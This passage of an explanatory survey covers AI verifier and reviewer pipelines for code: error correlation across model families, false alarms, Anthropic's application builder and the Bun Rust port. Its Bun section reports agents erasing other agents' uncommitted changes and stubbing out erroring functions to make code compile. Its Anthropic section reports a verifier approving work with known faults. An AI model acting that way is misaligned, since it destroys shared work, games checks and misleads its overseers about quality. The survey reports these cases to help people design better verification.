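Both problems were common on BigCodeBench-Hard. VeriMAP's checks accepted wrong results in 23.0% of cases and rejected correct ones in 21.6%, compared with 71.6% and 0% for the general verifier. These appear to be shares of all tasks. If so, the general verifier accepted every wrong program, while VeriMAP's checks accepted 17 of 44 wrong programs and rejected 16 of 30 correct ones. That makes *s* about 0.47 and *f* about 0.39, so a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by only 1.2. On Olympiads, 58.8% of the final answers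 were wrong, and the checks accepted wrong answers in 55.4% of cases. These figures seem to describe the results left after all retries, so a single check may catch more errors than they suggest.

VeriMAP's checks therefore seem more useful as feedback during the work than as a final verdict. An error message that shows the failing value helps the executor even if the full set of checks is a poor test of the finished program.

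When the planner writes a new plan, it could also loosen a check that the failed output didn't meet, because it has already seen that output. In Anthropic's coding system, by contrast, the models agree on the criteria before coding starts, and the Agent-as-a-Verifier system compiles them without seeing the result. A VeriMAP-style pipeline could keep the original criteria and require a written reason for every change to them.

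### Adversarial Review: checking the faults before fixing them

VeriMAP tests the executor's work, but nobody reviews the planner's checks before the executor starts. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, add a second model to the evaluator's side. A reviewer examines a plan or a piece of code and lists its faults. A critic then checks whether the reported faults are real and whether the reviewer missed any. The two exchange text until they agree, for up to five rounds, and nobody may edit the work during this exchange. The main agent then acts on the agreed list.

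The review restarts after each edit. The process ends when the reviewer finds nothing wrong on a first reading and the critic agrees immediately, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. On larger tasks, the main agent first writes a plan covering the cause of the bug, the proposed fix, the alternatives and the risks. The reviewer and critic review the plan before the agent writes any code, and later review the code.

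Qiu and Gill built the method in stages, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. They tested it on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They also used SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real code changes, to compare the models' comments with human reviewers' comments. They scored this comparison with F1, which combines the share of the model's comments that match a human's with the share of the humans' comments that the model found. MARS, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, uses three independent reviewers and a fourth model that weighs their reviews.

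| Method | Agents | LiveCodeBench | SWE-PRBench (F1) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| Self-review | 1 | 77% | – | – |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Adversarial Review with evidence rule | 3 | – | 0.533 | – |

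On LiveCodeBench, one or two reviewers made no real difference, but adding a critic to the single reviewer raised the score by 10 points. The critic may not account for the whole gain, because Adversarial Review also allowed repeated edits, while the agent with one reviewer edited its code only once. On SWE-bench Verified, Adversarial Review solved 18 more issues than the same agent without review and used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

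The critic helped most clearly with a bug in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, where clearing a chart made hidden axis labels reappear. The agent without review and the one using MARS both added code to hide the labels again, and both fixes failed the hidden tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer started with the same idea, but the critic objected. The main agent then changed the code that was erasing the setting that hid the labels. Its patch was less than half as long and passed the tests.

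On SWE-PRBench, the original version did worse than a single reviewer. Qiu and Gill found two reasons. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with a few tentative worries, and the critic endorsed them all and added another. In another, the critic spotted a real bug the reviewer had missed, then withdrew it after a confident reply that cited no code. They call this *false consensus*, agreement that the evidence doesn't support.

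To fix both problems, they required the critic to agree with a finding, cite code that contradicts it, or state a concern that it can't yet support. The reviewer must answer such a concern with code that either confirms the bug or rules it out. This raised the F1 score from 0.457 to 0.533, the best of the methods they tested. They measured this on the same 100 code changes in which they had found the two problems, so the improvement could be smaller on new ones. The SWE-bench Verified result comes from the version without the evidence rule.

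### What false alarms cost

An invented fault can waste effort and also make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have passed. One SWE-bench issue asked for a new option, `header_rows`, in the part of the astronomy library Astropy that writes tables. Without any review, the agent added the option in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer raised the case of a user calling the reading function separately, and the critic didn't flag this as outside the request. The main agent then wrote a new reading function, removed an existing setting, and failed the tests.

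Models also often report faults in correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and faulty versions of short programs and asked whether each version met its requirement. The models couldn't run any code. On the MBPP benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 451 when it also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix. The extra requirements also reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to almost none. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, changed less, with its rate of wrongful rejections on another benchmark, HumanEval, rising from 26% to 36%.

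An evaluator is always in the same position as GPT-4o with the longer instructions, because its job is to find faults and explain them. Of the explanations for the 4,190 wrongful rejections that Jin and Chen classified, 48% cited an alleged logic error, often without a testable example. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the request, 13% on an alleged mistake at a boundary that the code handled correctly, and 12% on a misreading of the request.

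Other kinds of false alarm appear in real projects. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that models reviewing several rounds of changes described optional improvements as defects and reported faults again after developers had fixed them. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), 13% of a sample of false alarms arose because the model didn't know the project's conventions. An evaluator therefore needs the current code and the project's rules, and its list should separate required fixes from suggestions.

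### Filtering the faults

Whether to filter the list of reported faults depends on how many real ones the filter discards. Suppose an evaluator reports ten faults, four real and six invented. Implementing and verifying a fix costs $1.40 per fault. Fixing an invented fault also has a 10% chance of breaking something, at a loss of $50, so each invented fault costs $6.40 on average. A filter that removes 80% of the invented faults saves about $31.

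If a real fault left in the program also costs $50, each one that the filter discards costs a net $48.60, because the pipeline saves the $1.40 it would have spent on fixing it. Not counting the filter's own cost, it saves money only if it discards less than about 16% of the real faults. All these prices and rates are invented, but a team can replace them with its own.

The most reliable way to filter out false fault reports is to reproduce each fault before anyone tries to fix it. For example, an evaluator might claim that a date function misreads 2026-04-03 under the day-first setting. An implementer who believed this could swap the day and month in dates that were already right. Running the original function on that date returns 3 April, which is correct, so the claim is false.

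*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a more serious example from a month-long search for security flaws with AI agents. Ten reviewers unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages. Another agent then compiled the library and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw didn't exist.

Jin and Chen automated a similar idea. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs the original and fixed versions on the same tests. It overturns the rejection if both versions pass and behave alike, or if the original passes and the fixed version fails. Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. The share of faulty programs accepted usually rose slightly, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o. But the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which correct programs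 are supposed to pass. With weaker tests, more faulty programs would probably be accepted.

Some real faults are hard to reproduce, such as those that depend on precise timing or on a particular type of computer. It is therefore better to record a failed reproduction as "unconfirmed" than as "false", unless the test directly contradicts the claim. A reproduction that seems to succeed can also mislead. In one of Agarwal's tests, a program meant to demonstrate a leak of secret data detected a value it had computed itself.

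Requiring the evaluator to give a location and a failing input takes less work, since it has to find both before it reports anything. This should eliminate many of the vague claims about logic errors. Jin and Chen suggest that the reviewer should also cite the exact part of the requirement that the code violates, which would expose invented requirements. Requiring a location works badly when code is missing. If nobody wrote a check that a user may see an invoice, there is no faulty line to cite, so the evaluator should be allowed to name where the check should be.

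A critic can assess claims that nobody can test by running code, but it can also persuade the other models to dismiss a real fault. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested models as filters for warnings from a conventional bug-finding program. The best method classified 93% to 94% of warnings correctly, but its recall stayed below the 90% the company expected, so people still had to review some warnings.

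Agarwal's AI critics rejected about 79% of around 171 suspected flaws. They unanimously dismissed one in the image-colour library Little CMS because the smallest file that could trigger it seemed to be 174 megabytes, too large for a practical attack. An agent told to look for a way to make the flaw exploitable then found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number. Agarwal didn't measure how many other real flaws the critics discarded. He suggests giving unanimously rejected findings to a fresh agent told to confirm them, but hasn't tested this yet.

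## Keeping the verifier independent of the implementer

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the implementer reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March under every setting, a verifier that reads it the same way will pass the broken fix. Pipeline builders can separate the two models in four ways, which deal with different errors:

| What to separate | How to do it | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
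|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Start the verifier in a new session, without the implementer's reasoning | Accepting a fix because the explanation sounds convincing | Misreadings that a model repeats in every session |
| Instructions | Have someone other than the implementer write the criteria and the verifier's prompt | Criteria that match the implementer's misreading | Mistakes in the request or in the criteria |
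| Model family | Use a model from another developer | Gaps in one model's knowledge, and any preference for its own answers | Mistakes that most models make |
| Source of evidence | Have the verifier run the program itself, with tests the implementer didn't write | False reports of success, and tests that repeat the misreading | Faults in behaviour that nobody tests |

### Why agreement can mislead

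If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults will get past both (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01).

If the checks tend to miss the same faults, the figure is higher. Score each check 1 when it misses a fault and 0 when it finds it. The chance that both miss is the product of the two averages plus the covariance, which equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 in 10% of cases has a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so the two standard deviations multiply to 0.09. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss is:

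0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

Together, the checks now miss 5.5% of faults. The second check catches only 45% of what the first one missed, instead of the 90% it would catch if the checks were independent.

The same problem affects verdicts. If two verifiers each accept 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work, and their errors are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 9.5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, on both correct and wrong work, the second acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 1.8.

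Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of nine models from seven families loses this way. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 sentence pairs with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth, where *r* is the average correlation:

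*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For this panel, the answer is about 2.2. All nine models agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member (71.8%). Differences in difficulty between the pairs explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. People often disagree about such sentences, though, so their majority view is weaker ground truth than a failing test.

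More accurate models can have more correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

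A few judges with the same weakness can also outvote the rest. In a separate panel of ten judges, Hossain and colleagues found 319 cases where the majority was wrong. Removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors made the majority right in 104 of them.

### Context

The evidence for hiding the implementer's reasoning is mixed. In Khullar and colleagues' study, models rated patches more accurately in a new conversation, but in Song's experiment, reviews in fresh sessions found about as many planted errors as reviews in the original session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reanalysed those reviews and added reviewers from other developers. A fresh review and an original-session review by the same model shared 59.9% of their combined findings, compared with 52.2% for two fresh reviews. Starting a new session therefore didn't seem to change which errors the model noticed.

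Polling the same model again doesn't add much information either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of repeated votes from one model. On LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, the votes of Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Using five votes instead of one raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Hiding the reasoning is still sensible because it takes little effort and prevents later stages from simply confirming what earlier ones concluded. This happened in a small pilot that Song describes, where a verifier and a "director" could see the earlier conclusions.

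### Instructions

If the implementer writes the verifier's prompt and acceptance criteria, even an otherwise independent verifier will judge the work by the implementer's misunderstandings of the task.

Verifiers can also make the same errors because they share a prompt. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that mixing model families under one shared prompt did not make their errors independent. But using different prompts doesn't reliably solve this. Hossain and colleagues built a panel of ten judges from five models, each used with two prompts. One prompt asked for a direct choice between two answers, and the other asked the model to score each answer first. On the main dataset, judges with the same type of prompt had no more errors in common than judges with different types.

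Changing the form of the task may work better than rewording it. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn programming tasks into formal specifications, exact statements of what a program must do. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. When the two were in different languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. Similarly, a verifier could work out its own test dates from the criteria instead of reusing the evaluator's test code, although some misreadings would probably remain.

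### Model family

The strongest early evidence that models from different developers have similar weaknesses came from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They wanted to know whether two models make the same mistakes more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers devised a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

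CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that both models choose the same option in a multiple-choice question, based on the probabilities they give each option. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

For example, suppose two models each get 80% of questions right, and each question has four options. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65.3%, of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. Two models that choose different wrong options count as disagreeing.

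Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

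They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. The study doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, and its models are now old. More recent measurements still show substantial correlations between developers:

| Task | Models | Error correlation | Faults both would miss if each missed 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted errors (Song) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 3.8% |
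| Relating two sentences (Kohli) | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Choosing the better answer (Hossain and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |

The first correlation is calculated from Song's counts. In one pair of reviews, the two models missed the same 65 of the 150 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent. The last column shows the result of the formula for two checks at each correlation.

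Correlations are even higher for some numerical tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures compare the sizes of errors, so they can't be used in the formula for missed faults.

Researchers disagree about whether models from the same developer are more alike than models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 between three Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different developers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect among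 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. Using a different model did lower the correlation, from 0.91 between two answers from the same model to 0.59 between answers from different models.

A much weaker model can be more independent without being more useful. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the leading models and five small open ones, but the small ones were right only 66% of the time. A panel of all the leading and small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

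#### Same-family and cross-family code review

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested every writer and reviewer combination of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex agent. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and had to return a final program. These are the shares of final programs that passed the hidden tests:

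| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Cross-family review gained 18.1 points when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, but lost 8.6 when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's programs that had failed and broke 13 that had passed, including one where it replaced a working method for finding a running median with one that failed. GPT-5.5 gained 15 tasks overall when it reviewed its own drafts, compared with 21 when Claude reviewed them, so most of the gain didn't require a reviewer from another family.

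Claude was also the stronger programmer on these problems, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its independence from the effect of its ability. A verifier that only returns a verdict can't break a program directly, but it can reject correct work. Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer first decide whether a program needs changing.

Song's results have the same complication. One review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the work, and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and that small difference could be chance, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. An automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

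The best reviewer may also depend on the type of work. Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code, but all the reviewers from other developers beat Claude on written tutorials, where GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 42.1% and Claude 24.5%.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) made self-preference a well-known concern. It linked models' preference for their own text to their ability to recognize it, in experiments on news summaries. Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model may be right to prefer its own work.

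*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* used a stricter comparison. The researchers took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge favoured that answer just as much, self-preference couldn't explain its choice. With this comparison, about half of the earlier results, including the news summaries, were no longer statistically significant.

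In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote each answer barely changed this preference, which was about 8% smaller when the authors were shown. A judge that treats a false medical claim as true may rate any answer containing it highly, whether or not the author is shown.

By contrast, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found no meaningful family preference when three models judged whether AI reviewers had detected errors inserted into scientific papers. Matching a comment to a known error probably leaves less room for preference than ranking medical answers.

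Models can also reject too many of their own correct answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. When it reviewed its answers in a separate call, it rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones and accepted 7 of the 48 wrong ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from another family, rejected only 1 correct answer but accepted 21 wrong ones.

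Answers that Gemini passed were therefore correct 83% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-OSS. After one round of revision, however, final accuracy was 58% with self-review and 64% with review by GPT-OSS, a difference that could be due to chance. Tanveer also counted the 16% of GPT-OSS's reviews that were unreadable as acceptances. This small pilot still shows that a verifier from another family isn't necessarily stricter, and that the reviewer whose passes are most reliable may not lead to the best final answers.

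### Source of evidence

Two models can misread a program in the same way, but running it shows what it does. Evidence from running the program can therefore remove errors that would remain after switching models. Xiang and colleagues note that their reviewers, which couldn't run code, probably did worse than reviewers with tools would have.

The verifier needs evidence that the implementer doesn't control, because the implementer's reports and tests can both be wrong. It should run the program in a clean copy of the environment, with tests that the implementer couldn't edit. If the task was to update a pull request, the verifier should check the pull request on the server.

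*Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee* describes how Danjou applies this approach in everyday programming. His review agents use the same underlying model and share its blind spots, so he treats their findings as leads to check. He relies on automatic checks that he wrote and read himself, then takes a final look.

Running the program doesn't help with inputs that nobody tries. Models can also agree on the wrong kind of check. Rhodes (2026) found in *Not Self-Decidable* that four models from three developers wrongly claimed that code could settle some of an agent's rules.

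### What the verifier should see

A verifier completely separated from the implementer can reject a correct fix. Suppose the implementer asks the program's owner what to do with 25/04/2026 under the month-first setting, and the owner says to keep reading it as 25 April. A verifier that doesn't know about this answer could reasonably reject the fix, because 25 can't be a month.

Much of this knowledge is never saved in a file. Danjou's examples are a customer who left because of an earlier version of a feature and a chat in which colleagues agreed not to change part of a program before a release. A verifier without that information can reject a sensible change or accept one the team had ruled out.

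A verifier from another developer may also lack information the implementer has. Song classified 1,995 false alarms from such reviewers by keyword and attributed 187 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of those 187, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool connected with the model that wrote the work didn't exist. A verifier with access to the installed software and its documentation could check before making that claim.

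Song also tested hiding the original request from the reviewers. The two weaker reviewers' F1 scores rose by 2.2 and 3.0 points, and the strongest reviewer's hardly changed, but Song didn't test whether these differences were significant. Hiding the request may suit a reviewer that looks for general faults, but a verifier needs the request to judge whether the change does what the user wanted.

The verifier should therefore receive:

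- **The task:** the user's original request and any later decisions by the program's owner, in their own words.
- **The criteria:** the list from before implementation, with a reason for every later change.
- **The result:** the changed files and the originals.
- **The environment:** a clean place to run the program, with the same software versions and documentation that the implementer had.

The verifier should not receive the implementer's reasoning, the implementer's claim that the fix works, or other reviewers' verdicts. The implementer's tests can stay among the changed files, but the verifier should treat them as part of the work under review.

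Sometimes the implementer has a good reason for a choice that looks wrong. After the first verdict, the pipeline can show the verifier the implementer's explanation, ask for a second verdict, and keep both on record. The verifier should change a fail to a pass only if the explanation points to something the verifier can confirm, such as the owner's message about 25 April.

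## The repair loop between implementer and verifier

When the verifier finds that a date fix still turns 31/02/2026 into 3 March, the pipeline can return the fault to the implementer and ask for a repair. The two models then work in a loop:

1. The implementer edits the code.
2. The verifier checks every criterion, including those that passed in the last round.
3. If everything passes, the pipeline accepts the change.
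4. If something fails, the verifier returns the fault and the implementer tries to repair it.
5. If the loop reaches its limit, or the verifier can't check a criterion, the pipeline stops and escalates the task to a stronger model or a person.

The verifier has to recheck criteria that already passed, because a repair can break them. An implementer might deal with 31 February by rejecting every date that isn't written day first. Criterion 3 would then pass, but 2026-04-03 would produce an error, so criterion 4 would fail.

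### What to tell the implementer

The verifier's feedback should at least give the failed criterion, the input, the actual result and the expected result. The verifier can also suggest a cause, which saves the implementer from having to find it if the suggestion is correct. A wrong suggestion may lead the implementer to change code that works, so the feedback should keep the suggested cause separate from the observed result.

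If the verifier reports the exact input that failed, the implementer could fix only that input. Given only the failing date 31/02/2026, it could add a line that rejects that one date. Criterion 3 would then pass, but 30/02/2026 would still become 2 March. To catch this, the verifier can hold back a few inputs, such as 30/02/2026 and 31/04/2026, and try them only once the listed criteria pass. If one of them fails, the pipeline has to reveal it to get a repair, and the verifier needs a new hidden input for the next round.

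The implementer also needs a short record of earlier attempts, or it may try the same repair twice.

### Anthropic's application builder

In March 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of such a loop in a system that builds whole applications from a short request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* names Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, as the person behind the system.

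Rajasekaran first tried the loop on web design, where no test can determine whether a page is good. The verifier opened each page in a browser, studied it, graded it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique. Rajasekaran gave the verifier scored examples so that its grades would match his own taste. Runs took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours.

After each critique, the implementer either refined the design or, if the scores weren't improving, tried a different one. By the ninth round, it had made a polished but predictable landing page for a Dutch art museum. In the tenth, it scrapped the page and built a three-dimensional room with art on the walls and doorways to other galleries. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

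For full applications, he added a planner that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification. He told it to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in them would spread into everything the implementer built. The implementer then worked in *sprints*, one feature at a time.

Before writing code for each sprint, the implementer proposed what it would build and how to check it. The verifier reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a *sprint contract*. After the implementer wrote the code, the verifier used Playwright, a browser automation tool, to click through the application as a user would. It also tested the server and the database. Each grading criterion had a minimum score, and the sprint failed if any score fell below its minimum.

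One test request was for a program for making retro video games, and the planner turned it into 16 features over ten sprints. According to the cost tables in *Harness design for long-running application development*, Anthropic's own account, a single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game, although characters could overlap with platforms and a high wall blocked one level.

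The comparison used one run of each system, and the full system attempted far more features than the single agent. Rajasekaran also didn't test the single agent with a $200 budget. The difference therefore can't be credited to the separate verifier alone.

The verifier's reports were specific, though. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. One fault the verifier reported was that dragging the mouse to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only at the two ends of the drag. It traced this to a fill function that the program didn't trigger properly when the user released the mouse button.

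#### A verifier that approved faulty work

The first versions of the verifier found real faults, reasoned that they didn't matter much, and approved the work anyway. They also tested only the obvious uses of a feature. Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with, and changed the verifier's prompt. He needed several rounds before he found the grading reasonable, and the verifier still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. Even so, he found it far easier to make a separate verifier sceptical than to make an implementer critical of its own work.

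A verifier that dismisses faults it has already found raises the false accept rate, *f*, even if it is good at finding them. A pipeline can partly prevent this by having the verifier record whether the change fails each criterion and having an ordinary program reject the change if it fails any. The minimum scores in Anthropic's system work somewhat like this, but the verifier can still give scores that are too high.

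*OSVerify*, the method in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), separates the two jobs more fully. One component looks for as many errors as it can in small pieces of a solution. Another checks each suspected error, with 16 votes on each in one experiment. The researchers also applied the method to two existing verifiers.

Making a verifier stricter can also make it reject more correct work, as happened with GPT-4o when Jin and Chen asked it to explain its rejections. Anyone who makes a verifier's prompt stricter should test it on both correct and faulty work. Rajasekaran compared the verifier's judgements with his own but published no figures for *s* or *f*.

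#### What later models made unnecessary

An earlier system used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to end its work too soon when it seemed to be running out of context (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once). Anthropic therefore periodically cleared the context and started a new agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets.

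Then he tried to simplify the system drastically, but it performed worse and he couldn't tell which missing part had caused the drop. He went back to removing one part at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, the sprints turned out to be unnecessary, and the verifier could check the whole application after each build. He kept the planner because the implementer built fewer features without it.

Rajasekaran concluded that the verifier was worth its cost only for work that the implementer couldn't do reliably alone. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the verifier gain was small when nearly all the work was already correct.

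He tested the simplified system by asking for a music production program that runs in a browser. It took three rounds:

| Round | Building | Checking | Main faults the verifier reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 7 min, $71.08 | 8.8 min, $3.24 | Users can't move clips on the timeline; instruments and effects have no visual controls |
| 2 | 1 h 2 min, $36.89 | 6.8 min, $3.09 | The record button doesn't record; users can't split clips or resize them by dragging |
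| 3 | 10.9 min, $5.88 | 9.6 min, $4.06 | Not given |

The total cost was $124.70, including 46 cents for the planner. The three checks made up 8% of that and the two rounds of repairs made up 34%, so most of the cost of verification came from acting on the verdicts. Claude can't hear, so the verifier's feedback was less useful for judging the music.

### The Bun port

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a similar loop to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its Zig version had 535,496 lines of code and recurring memory bugs, such as using memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

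*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port in detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both detailed cases here therefore come from employees of the company that sells the models.

Sumner began with a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust and a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Two adversarial reviewers checked the table. He then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before running it on the rest.

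Each loop used four copies of Claude. One wrote or repaired the code, two reviewed it, and the fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate contexts, saw only the changed code, and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, 16 loops ran at once.

Almost at once, agents that shared a copy of the project ran commands that set aside or erased uncommitted changes, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. A verifier that only checked whether the code compiled would have accepted them. Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He says both habits stopped within a few hours. In general, he corrected the instructions that produced bad code instead of repairing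 the code by hand.

Each kind of check found different faults:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Compiler | About 16,000 errors once the main parts of the new code could be compiled separately |
| Adversarial reviewers | Bugs in code that compiled, including serious memory errors |
| Existing tests | Failures in 972 test files at first, down to 23 after two days |
| Use and testing after the merge | 19 known regressions by 8 July |

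One bug the reviewers caught was in code that passed a connection to another library to close. The library closes connections a moment later, but the Rust code released the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the memory after its release and released it a second time. The reviewer explained this sequence and proposed a one-line fix that kept the memory in place until the library had finished. Sumner says the reviewers found many bugs, but he doesn't say how many of their findings were wrong.

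Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so they could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port 11 days after he started, once the tests passed on all platforms and he had confirmed that they were really running. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year.

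He also says nobody skipped or deleted a test. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' claims that the developers changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass, but gives no examples. Both claims could be true, because a test can be changed without being skipped or deleted. Comparing the old and new test files would show whether each claim is true, which is why the date criteria include that comparison.

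#### What the reviewers and tests missed

All 19 regressions got past the compiler, the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an assertion also added a file to the list that Bun uses to reload code during development. Zig runs that line in every build, but Rust removes it from release builds. Reloading therefore worked in test builds but failed for certain projects in the version that users would install.

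Another regression came from a placeholder in the Rust code, which set the size of a block of memory to 64 instead of the original 2,048, with a comment to fill in the real value later. This lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A third regression made an update command show the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

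Comparing the old and new code side by side is a poor way to find lines that look alike but act differently. Running both versions on the same inputs would be more likely to reveal them, but only if the inputs reach those lines. After the merge, Bun's developers began feeding automatically generated inputs to all of its *parsers*, the parts that read code and data files. By July, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

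Sumner had fixed all 19 regressions by the time he published the count. The stable release, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), came six weeks later, on 20 August, so the count doesn't include any regressions users found after the release.

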